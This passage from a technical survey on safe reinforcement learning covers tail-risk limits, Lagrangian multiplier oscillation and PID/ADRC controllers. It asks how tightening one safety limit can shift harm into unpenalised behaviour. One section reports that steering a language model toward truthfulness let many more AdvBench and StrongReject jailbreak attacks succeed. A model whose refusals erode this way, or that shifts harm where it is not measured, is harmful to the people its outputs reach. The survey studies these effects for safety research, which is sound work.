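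| Average at most 0, counting only positive costs | 1 | No |
| Every answer at most 0 | 2 (highest cost) | No |

The confidence requirement addresses a different problem: designers estimate the average cost from a finite sample. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train a model against a pessimistic estimate, the sample average plus a multiple of the standard deviation. They then test the model on prompts held back from training. If the upper confidence bound on the average cost exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

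In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, the method never returned a model that broke the limit. Thirty successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, so the result only narrowly supports the guarantee. In a second experiment, with one run at each of five limits, the new method met all five, while Safe RLHF failed at the two strictest, −9 and −12. But the guarantee covers only the average, and a model with 50 unsafe answers in 100 can pass the test. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in training. Chittepu and colleagues note that harmful prompts could become more common, or users could rephrase them to evade detection.

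Fixed penalties can have the same gap. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, penalise only the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit, using a weight that stays constant during training. They prove that a large enough weight keeps the excess small. If rewards lie between 0 and 10, a weight of 100 keeps it to at most 0.1. Peng and colleagues discard negative values before averaging, but Pandit and colleagues average first, so with a limit of 0 their penalty on the 100 answers would be zero. They state that they enforce safety in expectation, and argue that limiting the single worst answer would make training brittle.

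Their cost model does reduce compensation, however, because it is trained on answers labeled safe or unsafe and gives scores between 0 and 1. Converting the 100 scores from log-odds to probabilities turns −3 into 0.05 and +2 into 0.88, for an average of 0.46, so the model would fail a limit of 0.1. With such scores, a limit on the average roughly limits the share of unsafe answers, but it does not control which users receive them.

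Tail-risk limits apply directly to the worst cases. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version for language models that averages the reward of the worst fraction of answers to each prompt, so better answers to a prompt cannot offset the worst ones. Training still averages these values over all prompts, so a gain on one prompt can offset a loss on another.

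The average within the tail can still hide an extreme case. If nine of the worst ten answers in a hundred score −1 and the other scores +9, their average is 0. Using a small fraction also requires a lot of data, since the worst 1% of 100 episodes is a single episode. Sootla and colleagues used 1% for the tail-risk limit in their table. The limit nearly eliminated the average cost on both Goal tasks, but the 99th percentile was still above 30. On Reacher, the method failed to keep costs within the limit.

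Another approach compares whole distributions. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) aims to make a model's costs stochastically smaller than a reference model's, meaning that they exceed any given threshold no more often. Training that met this condition would prevent the kind of displacement that the mountain road causes. It would not remove harm that the reference model already does, and if the distribution combines all prompts, unsafe answers could still move from one group of users to another.

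### Limits on every episode and every state

Sauté RL sets a budget for each episode instead of limiting the average across episodes. The agent observes the remaining budget, which starts at the limit and falls with each cost. Once the budget runs out, the agent receives a fixed penalty at each step for the rest of the episode. With a large enough penalty, the best policy keeps every episode within the budget, if any policy can.

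On Car Goal, this method reduced the 99th percentile to zero and lowered the average task score only from 2.96 to 2.81. In separate tests on the Point robot, a few episodes still exceeded the budget. An extremely large penalty caused more violations on the double pendulum, and Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems. They did not cover several constraints at once.

The fixed penalty also creates a new problem, because once the budget runs out, further harm in that episode does not change the agent's score. Lowering the budget could therefore increase the damage in episodes where the robot starts too close to a hazard to stay within it.

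*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) shows how the choice of penalty affects the harm left in the worst cases. The agent tracks its accumulated cost. In one version, an episode that exceeds the limit incurs a penalty proportional to its total cost, so further harm still lowers the score. In another, the penalty is the same however far the episode exceeds the limit, so it limits the probability of a violation but not its size.

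For the proportional penalty, they also calculate a weight large enough to keep the probability of a violation below a chosen level. This weight is the difference between the best reward with no limit and the best reward when no episode may exceed the limit, divided by the product of the permitted probability and the limit. If those rewards are 10 and 8 and the limit is 25, a weight of 1.6 is enough to keep the chance of a violation below 5%, and a weight of 8 is enough for 1%. An infinite weight rules out violations.

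Even a limit on every episode does not control when harm occurs within it. Researchers have therefore also tried setting a limit for every state, such as each combination of a car's position and speed. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a single multiplier enforces such limits poorly because it applies the same penalty weight in every state, which tends to make an agent too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones.

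One method trains a neural network to give each state its own multiplier. Near an obstacle, the multiplier rises with the robot's speed, because a faster robot needs more room to brake. On eight simulated tasks, the method had the best overall combination of reward and cost among those compared.

Some harm can still occur despite these limits. To avoid excessive caution, the experiments allow an expected future cost of 0.1 from each state, roughly a one-in-ten chance of one unsafe step soon afterwards. The cost estimate averages over five sampled actions, which may not include a rare dangerous one. The multiplier network also learns only from states the robot has visited and has to extrapolate to others.

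## Why the penalty weight oscillates, and what swings with it

Any method that uses a multiplier must set the multiplier's value while the agent is still learning. The ordinary update, λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − d)), tends to push the multiplier too high and then too low, and the agent's behaviour changes with it. If the agent meets the limit by doing more of some unpenalised harm, that harm may rise and fall too, and the amount that remains may depend on when training stops.

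### A running total of past errors

As long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past gaps between cost and limit. Engineers call this integral control. A heater controlled this way would keep turning up as long as the room was too cold. It would reach its highest power just as the room reached the right temperature, and the room would then get too hot.

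The multiplier reacts just as late. While cost is over the limit, λ keeps rising, even if cost is already falling fast. λ peaks when cost returns to the limit, and by then it is too high. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* plots this for a four-legged Safety Gym robot with a cost limit of 200. The multiplier trails the cost by a quarter of a cycle throughout training.

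Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel explain the pattern with an equation that Platt and Barr published in 1988. Here x is the agent's behaviour, f(x) is a quantity to minimise, such as the negative of the reward, and g(x) is the cost minus the limit. One dot over a letter means its rate of change during training, and two dots mean the rate of change of that rate. The derivation has four steps.

1. The agent changes its behaviour so as to reduce f + λg, which gives ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g.
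2. The multiplier accumulates error at a rate α, so λ̇ = αg.
3. Differentiating the first equation gives ẍ = −(∇²f + λ∇²g)ẋ − λ̇∇g.
4. Replacing λ̇ with αg gives

ẍ + Mẋ + αg∇g = 0, where M = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

The same equation describes a weight on a spring in a thick liquid. The last term acts as the spring, pulling behaviour back towards the limit, and M acts as the liquid's drag. M is also the matrix that linked fast driving to pavement driving in the formula for small changes. Platt and Barr showed that if M is positive definite, behaviour settles at the limit, though it may swing past the limit several times first.

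If f = ½(x − 2)² and g = x − 1, the agent would choose x = 2 without the constraint, which limits x to 1. The equation becomes ẍ + ẋ + α(x − 1) = 0. Its damping ratio, the drag divided by the least drag that would prevent overshooting, is 1/(2√α), or 0.5 at α = 1. If training starts at x = 2 with λ = 0, then at α = 1 the multiplier λ has risen to 1.30 when x first reaches the limit, above its correct final value of 1. The excess pushes x down to 0.84, an overshoot of about 16% of x's initial distance from the limit. x then drifts back slightly above the limit before it settles.

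An unpenalised behaviour can swing too. In the driving example with ρ = 0.5, training keeps moving pavement driving x₂ towards 1 − 0.5x₁, where x₁ is fast driving. When an excessive multiplier pushes fast driving too low, pavement driving rises too high after a short delay.

### Adding a reaction to the present

To reduce the oscillation, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel make the multiplier depend on the current error as well as the accumulated error. In continuous time this adds a term βġ to λ̇, and the drag becomes M + β∇g∇gᵀ. The added matrix never reduces the drag. In the example, β = 1 increases the drag from 1 to 2, which raises the damping ratio to 1 and removes the overshoot.

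Their full method also reacts to the latest change in cost. It sets

λ = max(0, K_P × current error + K_I × accumulated error + K_D × latest rise in cost),

where the three K's are weights that the designer chooses. Engineers call this a PID controller, for proportional, integral and derivative. The derivative term counts only rises in cost, so it resists them without slowing any fall. With K_P and K_D at zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary update.

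Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel tested the method in Safety Gym. In most of the environments, cost under the ordinary update either oscillated or overshot the limit and settled slowly. In one button-pressing task, they trained the four-legged robot at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Cost and reward both oscillated under the ordinary update, and a proportional term damped both. The swings in reward show that the robot's task performance was changing along with its safety.

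Raising K_I, the multiplier's learning rate, made the swings smaller and faster until they disappeared. In the example above, a higher rate α instead increases the overshoot if training starts at x = 2. The starting point could explain the difference. An untrained robot that barely moves, and so causes little harm, might start at x = 0. The multiplier would then stay at zero until x passed the limit, after which a faster multiplier would stop the rise sooner.

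| Multiplier rate α | Damping ratio | Overshoot when starting at x = 2 | Largest excess over the limit when starting at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 16% | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 44% | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 85% | 0.09 |

However, a very high K_I, which makes the multiplier respond fast, reduced reward in the Safety Gym runs. Plots of the first 500 updates show that the weight on cost jumped between its extremes, so the robot alternated between learning almost entirely from reward and almost entirely from cost. With a moderate K_I and a proportional term, the weight stayed fairly steady and the robot could learn from reward at every update. In all four environments where K_I was varied, the proportional term reduced total violations during training for every K_I below 0.1.

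They also raised the limit during training, but did not lower it. When the limit rose from 10 to 35 on a simple navigation task, the derivative term made the cost rise more gradually and overshoot less. Lowering a limit partway through training could cause similar swings in the other direction, with the agent temporarily safer on the measured harm than the new limit requires. Any displacement of harm into unconstrained dimensions would then be temporarily larger too.

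### The delivery robot that keeps changing its mind

The delivery robot with three routes shows how large such a swing can be. Suppose the limit is 0.3 collisions per trip, η is 10, and in each round of training the robot immediately switches to whichever route has the highest penalised reward. As before, route A is best while λ is below 5, and route B, which runs along the pavement, is best while λ is between 5 and 30.

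| Round | Multiplier λ | Route | Collisions per trip | Obstructions per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | A | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | A | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | B | 0.1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | A | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | B | 0.1 | 1 |

From then on, λ alternates between 4 and 6. Average collisions approach the limit of 0.3 and average reward approaches 9, the best the limit permits, though the robot never learns the even mix of routes that achieves both. Obstruction keeps jumping between 0 and 1, but a designer who watched only the long-run averages of reward and collisions would think training had succeeded.

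A smaller η does not stop the robot from switching completely from one route to the other. With η = 1.5, the switching continues, although the multiplier takes longer to climb and then alternates between 4.8 and 5.1.

These swings also make displacement hard to measure. The optimal robot makes 0.5 obstructions per trip at this limit and none at a limit of 0.5. An experimenter who saved the policy from round 99 would find that it caused no obstructions but exceeded the limit. The policy from round 100 would obstruct the pavement on every trip. Averaging over many late rounds gives the right answer of about 0.5 obstructions per trip, although no policy the robot used behaves like that average.

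This is an illustration with an idealised robot, and there is no direct evidence yet that real training produces such swings in an unpenalised harm. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel recorded reward and the constrained cost, as did others who have measured these oscillations. With little extra work, an experimenter could count one more kind of harm at every checkpoint of an ordinary PPO-Lagrangian run and see whether it rises and falls with λ.

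Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found that the policy itself can flip. They trained an agent on their "monitoring problem", in which it must divide its time among three places. The probability that the agent would stay in the first of the two required regions once it got there jumped between 0 and 1, and neither extreme solves the problem. In one run of 400,000 short episodes, the policy switched about 8,000 episodes after the multiplier crossed the critical value, because the agent had to relearn its behaviour. The multiplier kept growing during that delay, which made the temporary violations larger.

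### A correct price with a wrong policy

Even if the designer knew the correct multiplier in advance, fixing λ there would not necessarily stop the switching. For the delivery robot that value is 5, where routes A and B tie, so a fixed multiplier gives it no reason to choose the even mix. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) calls the belief that a fixed multiplier is enough the "scalarization fallacy".

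The monitoring problem has the same difficulty. From a third place the agent must move to one of the two regions, and from a region it can stay or go back to the third place. It earns 1 for each time step in the third place and λ₁ or λ₂ for each time step in a region. If both weights are below 1, the agent earns most by spending half its time in the third place. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, it earns most by staying in the first region forever. The right policy, which chooses between the two available moves by coin toss, is optimal only when both weights equal 1, but then every policy earns the same, so the wrong policies are optimal too.

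This may appear to contradict the earlier result that the lowest Lagrangian bound equals the best permitted reward, which Paternain and colleagues call a zero duality gap. But that result concerns values, not policies. For the delivery robot, both values are 9:

- Always taking A earns 10 and exceeds the limit by 0.2, so the Lagrangian is 10 − 5 × 0.2 = 9.
- Always taking B earns 8 and stays 0.2 below the limit, so the Lagrangian is 8 + 5 × 0.2 = 9.
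- An even mix earns 9 and meets the limit exactly, so the Lagrangian is 9.

All three have the same Lagrangian value, but only the last is an optimal solution to the constrained problem. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues state that every optimal policy maximises the Lagrangian at the correct multiplier, but a policy that maximises it need not be optimal or even meet the limit. They expect such ties to be common, because an unconstrained problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, while a constrained one often requires some randomness.

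Because of the tie, a designer who knows the exact penalty weight on collisions still can't tell whether the robot will obstruct nobody or obstruct the pavement on every trip. The weight was derived from reward and collisions alone, and obstruction is unpenalised.

They accept the switching and control it. They train the agent to behave optimally for every value of the multiplier λ, which it receives as an extra input, and keep updating λ after deployment. They prove that, with probability 1, the agent's long-run averages then meet all the requirements, and that its reward is close to the best possible. In a larger test with four regions, each with a different minimum time, all 100 runs met the requirements.

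With this method, the delivery robot would never stop alternating between A and B. Its average obstruction would be the optimal 0.5, but the timing of the obstruction would depend on how often λ was updated. With daily updates, the pavement would be clear one day and obstructed on every trip the next. Choosing at random between A and B before each trip would spread the same harm more evenly. This is easy with two routes, but for an agent trained by the ordinary method it can require storing a long series of neural networks and picking one at random each time, which Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider impractical.

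### Violations that cancel out

The alternating robot would also have met the guarantees in most of the older theorems about this kind of training. Many of them bound regret, the total shortfall over all episodes, so extra safety in one episode can offset a violation in another. Averaging over training time can hide these violations, much as averaging across situations can hide unsafe answers.

Such bounds hold because each update adds at least η(cost − d) to λ. If λ starts at zero, the total excess cost so far can therefore never be more than λ/η. If λ also stays bounded, the average excess shrinks towards zero as training continues, however much the policy swings. After 100 rounds, the delivery robot's excess collisions add up to 0.4 when rounds under the limit offset rounds over it. If only the rounds over the limit count, the total is 10.2, and it grows by 0.2 every second round.

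In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) call the total without cancellation between episodes the strong regret. They note that a vehicle that hits a wall in one episode does not make up for the crash by driving too cautiously in the next. They credit Efroni and colleagues with pointing out in 2020 that no one knew whether a primal-dual method could control strong regret.

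They also tested whether the problem occurs in practice, using randomly generated environments with five states and five actions. They made reward and safety conflict, because otherwise the agent could easily satisfy the constraint and no oscillation would appear. The standard method kept violating the constraint for as long as they ran it. A higher learning rate made the oscillation faster but did not change its size. This is closer to the delivery robot result than to the Safety Gym runs.

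Violations can be ruled out from the start of training, but this requires more knowledge, such as a policy the designer already knows to be safe. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) starts from such a policy and has the agent overestimate costs wherever it has little data. With high probability, this keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode. Overestimating costs affects behaviour in the same way as tightening the limit, so an agent trained this way could displace more harm early in training than later.

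### Training that settles on one policy

People usually deploy the final policy from training, so recent theory has concentrated on last-iterate guarantees, which apply to that policy rather than to an average over training. Ding and colleagues gave the first such guarantee with a definite convergence rate for methods that update the policy and the multiplier together at the same speed. One of their two methods adds an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, to the agent's objective, along with a small term that pulls the multiplier towards zero. The other uses optimistic gradients, which predict the next update from the previous one.

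The entropy bonus is enough to stop the delivery robot's oscillation. With a bonus weight of 0.5, the robot chooses each route with a probability proportional to exp(penalised reward/0.5), so its behaviour changes gradually as λ passes 5 instead of switching abruptly. Starting from zero with η = 10, the multiplier rises to 1.9, 3.6, 4.6 and 4.9 and settles close to 5, where the robot takes A and B about equally often and makes about 0.5 obstructions per trip.

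The entropy bonus makes the amount of unpenalised harm predictable, but not necessarily small. Suppose the robot also has the fourth route discussed earlier, which matches B in reward and collisions but obstructs nobody. It would then take A on about half its trips and divide the rest evenly between B and the fourth route, for about 0.25 obstructions per trip. The robot would not settle on the fourth route, because the bonus rewards variety regardless of obstructions.

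Ding and colleagues analysed a single constraint and assumed that the environment was known. Müller and colleagues extended the regularised method to several constraints and to environments that the agent has to explore. Their bound on strong regret grows as K^0.93, where K is the number of episodes. The average violation therefore shrinks, but extremely slowly. Halving the guaranteed error takes about 16,000 times as many episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. The method did better than this in their simulations, and they regard the theoretical settings as too pessimistic.

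In September 2026, *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, by Tran, Huynh and colleagues, reduced that factor to 64 for comparable problems. The best known lower bound would allow a factor of 4, so a further reduction may be possible. The paper also extended the guarantees to environments with too many states to list, provided they have a suitable mathematical structure. In a small synthetic test over 15,000 policy updates, regularisation substantially reduced the oscillation. The paper leaves neural networks of the kind used in Safety Gym to future work.

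Errors in estimating rewards and costs are one obstacle to that extension. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) derives a bound with one term that shrinks with longer training and others that depend on the approximation error divided by the regularisation strength. More training does not remove those other terms, and weaker regularisation makes them larger. A designer who wants less artificial randomness in the final policy therefore needs more accurate estimates.

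### Newer controllers

Researchers who train neural networks have mostly tried to improve the controller. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that oscillation is still common near the limit, and *CSPO* (2026) notes that PID control reduces it but adds more settings to tune. The problem can be worse when a network gives each state its own multiplier. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed a method for training such networks, found that an update meant for one state also changes the multipliers of others, which can wrongly penalise safe places near a hazard.

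*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) to make two changes to the multiplier. First, instead of imposing the final limit d immediately, the controller starts with the agent's current cost as its target and lowers it smoothly towards d. Second, an observer keeps a running estimate of everything else that is pushing the cost up or down, which the controller uses to correct the multiplier before an error builds up. PID control is a special case of the resulting formula.

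They compared the controllers on two simulated driving tasks with four learning algorithms. The table gives the percentage of training during which cost exceeded the limit.

| Learning algorithm | CarPush: ordinary / PID / ADRC | RacecarGoal: ordinary / PID / ADRC |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68 / 62 / 42 | 81 / 72 / 47 |
| TRPO | 55 / 45 / 29 | 64 / 49 / 34 |
| DDPG | 66 / 52 / 47 | 71 / 72 / 68 |
| TD3 | 81 / 70 / 41 | 75 / 73 / 71 |

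ADRC had the lowest violation rate in every case, but the agents still broke the limit often. For DDPG and TD3 on the second task, the improvement was within the variation between runs. Much of the benefit seems to come from the moving target. In a test with PPO on RacecarGoal, the violation rate was 33% with the full method and 65% without the moving target. The method still needs tuning. Changing one of its gains from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate on the same task from 20% to 70%, which was still below the 79% with PID control.

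The controllers also produced different average costs for the same nominal limit. With PPO on RacecarGoal, the average cost during training was 54 under the ordinary update and 30 under ADRC. If avoiding hazards displaces harm in that task, the agent under ADRC would have displaced more harm during training because it avoided more hazards. A fair comparison of two controllers' side effects would therefore hold average cost equal.

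### How much the setting matters

Spoor and colleagues' curves of reward against cost showed that trained agents can be far from optimal. On the same eight tasks, with two limits per task, they also compared three ways of choosing the multiplier: a fixed value, the ordinary update and a PID update. No method was consistently best. The results for a navigation task (Goal) and a task in which a four-legged robot must run without exceeding a speed limit (Ant) show how much the outcome can change with the method.

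| Task and cost limit | Ordinary update: reward / cost | PID update: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, 10 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 |
| Goal, 25 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| Ant, 25 | 3,387 / 27.8 | 3,332 / 18.6 |
| Ant, 400 | 2,727 / 323.5 | 2,204 / 376.7 |

On Goal, lowering the limit from 25 to 10 reduced cost by 16.5 under the ordinary update but by only 3.4 under PID, where cost stayed far over the limit. A displacement experiment with that PID controller would barely have tested tightening. Its displacement rate would also be unreliable, because the denominator would be a drop in cost not much larger than the variation between runs. On Ant, agents with the much looser limit earned less reward on average, so training did not find the best policies. Reward also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 4,392 for the PID agents at the looser limit.

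These results are weak evidence against PID control in general. Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID setting, with no derivative term, and acknowledge this as a limitation. The integral gain was 0.0001, while the ordinary update used a step size of 0.035, so the PID multiplier may have risen too slowly on Goal.

Even a good setting may not transfer to another task. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the correct multiplier also becomes 10 times as large, and a controller with the old settings takes too long to reach it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel found that rescaling the two training signals to equal strength made learning curves nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales. Spoor and colleagues used the same rescaling, but the best multiplier still varied greatly between tasks.

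Individual runs can exceed a limit even when the average run stays within it, so Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than they need. Ding and colleagues suggest adding a margin to the constraint so that the final policy does not violate it. Adding a margin tightens the constraint, so it can also displace harm. If the delivery robot's owner needs at most 0.3 collisions per trip but sets the limit at 0.2 to be safe, an optimal robot will obstruct the pavement on 75% of its trips instead of 50%. A steadier controller would let the owner use a smaller margin, which would reduce obstructions in this case.

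## Experiments that tighten a safety limit and measure something else

To test displacement directly, researchers would train agents at several settings of one limit and measure a harm that neither the reward nor any limit covers. Such tests are very rare. Researchers who vary a limit on a simulated robot usually record only the reward and the quantity they limit, as Spoor and colleagues did when they tested 25 values of the multiplier. In the closest tests, researchers reduce one fault in a language model by editing the model or its prompt, without reinforcement learning.

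### Fixing one fault in a language model and scoring others

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, made a language model more truthful in small steps and checked at each step whether it still refused harmful requests. They used a technique called steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activations while it runs. To find the list, they trained a very small add-on to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on wrong answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Adding this list to the activations produces more false answers, and subtracting it has the opposite effect.

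The table shows accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA questions and the share of harmful requests that succeeded on two safety tests, AdvBench and StrongReject.

| Steering towards truthfulness | TruthfulQA accuracy | AdvBench attacks that succeed | StrongReject attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (towards falsehood) | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
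| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Between settings 0 and 5, the error rate falls by 11.7 percentage points and the success rate of AdvBench attacks rises by 74 points, a displacement rate of about 6.3. Most of the rise in successful attacks comes between settings 2 and 4. An experimenter who stopped at setting 2 would have found a small gain in accuracy and an equally small loss of safety.

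The delivery robot obstructed the pavement because that route earned more reward than the alternatives, but nothing rewards the steered model for answering harmful requests. Mahmoud and colleagues trace the effect to attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between words. Some of the heads that contribute to false answers also contribute to refusals, so suppressing them to reduce false answers also weakens refusals. When the researchers altered the 20 heads with the most overlap in the original model, many more attacks succeeded. Harm can therefore move because two behaviours share parts of a network, even if the second earns no reward, and a designer who looked only for higher-reward alternatives would miss this.

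Strong steering can also damage a model in general, and steering equally far in a random direction would show how much of the effect comes from that damage. Two earlier methods of improving truthfulness also made attacks succeed more often, so the result does not depend on this one direction, but both also intervene in the model's activations. With that reservation, this is the clearest case of displacement among these experiments. The displacement was at least partly avoidable. Mahmoud and colleagues identified the features involved in refusal and prevented further training from altering them, and the model kept refusing harmful requests.

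Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, covered more models but tested each technique at only one strength. They tested four techniques for reducing stereotypes in ten language models. Two of the techniques remove a "bias direction" from the activations, one edits the model's weights, and one adds an instruction to the prompt. Each intervention targeted one kind of bias (gender, profession, race or religion), and the researchers scored all four. Of the 160 interventions, 20.6% significantly improved the score for the targeted bias. Of the 480 scores for untargeted biases, 31.5% became significantly worse.

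The second figure overstates displacement because the score combines bias with coherence. Each test item gives the model a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and three possible continuations: one stereotyped, one that contradicts the stereotype and one irrelevant. Coherence is the percentage of items on which the model assigns a higher probability to a relevant continuation than to the irrelevant one. The score multiplies coherence by a fairness factor, which is highest when the model favours the stereotype half the time. A model that has a coherence of 90 and favours the stereotype 60% of the time scores 90 × 40/50 = 72. If its coherence falls to 80 and its preferences stay the same, it scores 64. That drop would count as a side effect, even though the model has become worse at language and no more biased.

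Many interventions also failed to reduce the bias they targeted. Weight editing made the model favour the targeted stereotypes less often in 72.5% of cases, but the other three techniques did so in only 35% to 45%. Across all four techniques, 78 of 160 attempts succeeded. If the targeted bias did not fall, a rise in another bias is damage rather than displacement. For example, interventions against racial bias lowered the score for race by an average of 1.70 points and the score for profession by 3.20.

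Some displacement remains. When Chand and colleagues plotted changes in stereotyping alone, they found a dense cluster of interventions that reduced the targeted bias and increased another. Other interventions reduced both. The largest effects in either direction appeared in the religion scores, which are based on only 78 items, so changing one answer moves a score by 1.3 percentage points. The experiment is good evidence that reducing one bias can increase another, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how often this happens.

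### Robots with one limit

In experiments with simulated robots, changing a single limit usually changes performance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied a cost limit of 20 to every task in a standard suite. In the Push and Button tasks, the agents obeyed the limit by giving up most of the task, and rewards fell close to zero for all the training methods. PPO-Lagrangian earned rewards of 1.81 and 2.62 on these tasks, with costs of 19.8 and 18.5.

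*SB-TRPO* (2025) tests the opposite change, raising the cost limit from zero to 15. On easier tasks, the agents became less safe but earned little extra reward. On harder tasks, reward rose modestly. These results suggest that a strict limit on an easy task may reduce reward very little. Moghimi and Ávila Pires ran one trained agent at several cost limits on the Goal task with a simulated car, and its reward rose with the limit. All three experiments compare reward with the constrained cost, so they can detect lost performance but not harm that moved into unconstrained dimensions.

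### Robots with several limits

Experiments with several costs come closer, because they record more than one harm. In *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) classify pairs of constraints by comparing the gradients of their costs, calculated over the numbers in the policy's neural network. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 if two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The designer chooses the thresholds:

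- Two constraints conflict if their similarity is at or below a negative threshold, so that a small change in the policy that lowers one cost tends to raise the other.
- They are redundant if the similarity is at or above a positive threshold, so that lowering one cost tends to lower the other.
- They are independent if the similarity is close to zero.

The classification depends on the current policy. In one of the paper's examples, a car is about to leave its lane and hit another vehicle. Staying in the lane and avoiding a collision require the same correction, so those constraints are redundant. A minimum speed, however, conflicts with staying in the lane. These relationships could be different at another moment.

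Yao and colleagues used three costs in their experiments, each of which adds 1 whenever the robot breaks a rule. The first covers crossing a boundary or hitting an obstacle, the second driving too fast, and the third driving too slowly. The first two are likely to be redundant, because a fast robot is more likely to leave the permitted area. The two speed costs are likely to conflict. They trained robots on the first two costs and then on all three.

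They compared gradient shaping with three other methods. The simplest adds up all the penalties. A second penalises only the cost furthest over its limit, and a third penalises one cost chosen at random at each update. Gradient shaping goes through the costs in random order and drops any that is redundant or conflicts with one it has already kept. It then chooses one of the remaining costs at random for the update.

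The next table shows results for PPO-Lagrangian on a task that rewards robots for travelling in a circle. Each cell gives the reward and the worst normalised cost, which is the highest ratio of any cost to its limit. A ratio above 1 means the robot exceeded at least one limit.

| Method | Ball, two costs | Ball, three costs | Car, two costs | Car, three costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add all penalties | 260.2 / 0.88 | 40.5 / 1.02 | 137.0 / 0.61 | 17.9 / 3.13 |
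| Penalise the worst cost | 245.4 / 1.16 | 28.9 / 1.84 | 165.7 / 0.81 | −6.9 / 5.99 |
| Gradient shaping | 271.6 / 1.03 | 214.0 / 0.98 | 220.7 / 1.04 | 199.4 / 0.62 |

When the researchers added the low-speed limit to the car task, the simplest method's worst cost rose from 0.61 to 3.13. The car also earned almost no reward, which suggests that it was barely moving. A nearly stationary car breaks the low-speed limit, so the rise probably comes from that added cost and not from harm displaced into either of the other two. Yao and colleagues describe agents getting stuck near their starting behaviour because the conflicting penalties push them back whenever they leave it. They also argue that averaging the penalties should in principle lead to the best policy. Gradient shaping kept most of the reward with all three limits in place, so much of the lost performance came from the training method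 and not from the limits.

Choosing a cost at random earned more reward but often broke the limits, and the explanation suggests another way for harm to move. With one boundary limit and one speed limit, each receives half the updates. If the designer adds eight more speed limits with slightly different thresholds, the boundary limit receives one update in ten. The boundary limit still applies, but training does much less to enforce it. Yao and colleagues warn of this kind of neglect. They also tested the methods with growing numbers of near-duplicate limits, and agents trained on randomly chosen costs still earned high rewards unsafely. The test plotted all three costs separately, but every cost had a limit and the thresholds of existing limits did not change.

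The gradient comparison could be extended to an unpenalised harm if someone measures that harm. A strongly negative similarity would indicate that reducing the limited cost directly tends to raise the other harm. A similarity near zero would not rule out a trade-off, because the two harms may still be linked through the reward, as fast driving and pavement driving were.

### When one number hides the others

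A cost below its limit has a multiplier of zero, so training does not penalise the agent for increasing it until it reaches the limit. Experiments with several limits can therefore show harm moving to a cost that is still below its limit, but only if researchers report each cost separately. Reporting only the highest ratio of cost to limit can hide the shift. Suppose a robot has limits of 10 collisions and 20 obstructions, and causes 9 and 4. Its highest ratio is 9/10 = 0.9. The designer lowers the collision limit to 5, and the robot now causes 4 collisions and 16 obstructions. Both ratios are now 0.8, so the highest ratio has improved even though obstructions have quadrupled.

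*CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) also uses this measure. Ni and colleagues train agents on recorded data and give them the remaining allowance for each cost as an input, so that a user can change several limits without retraining. They test combinations of limits increasingly far from those in the data. An earlier model of this type broke its limits severely on unfamiliar combinations, and a faster version did better but still failed when several limits changed at once. *CORMA* improves on both by training a separate component for each constraint and combining their predictions. The earlier failures complicate measuring displacement this way, because if a second cost rises after the user tightens the first limit, the agent may have found a new route to the reward, or it may be responding badly to an unfamiliar combination.

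### Training on general human preferences

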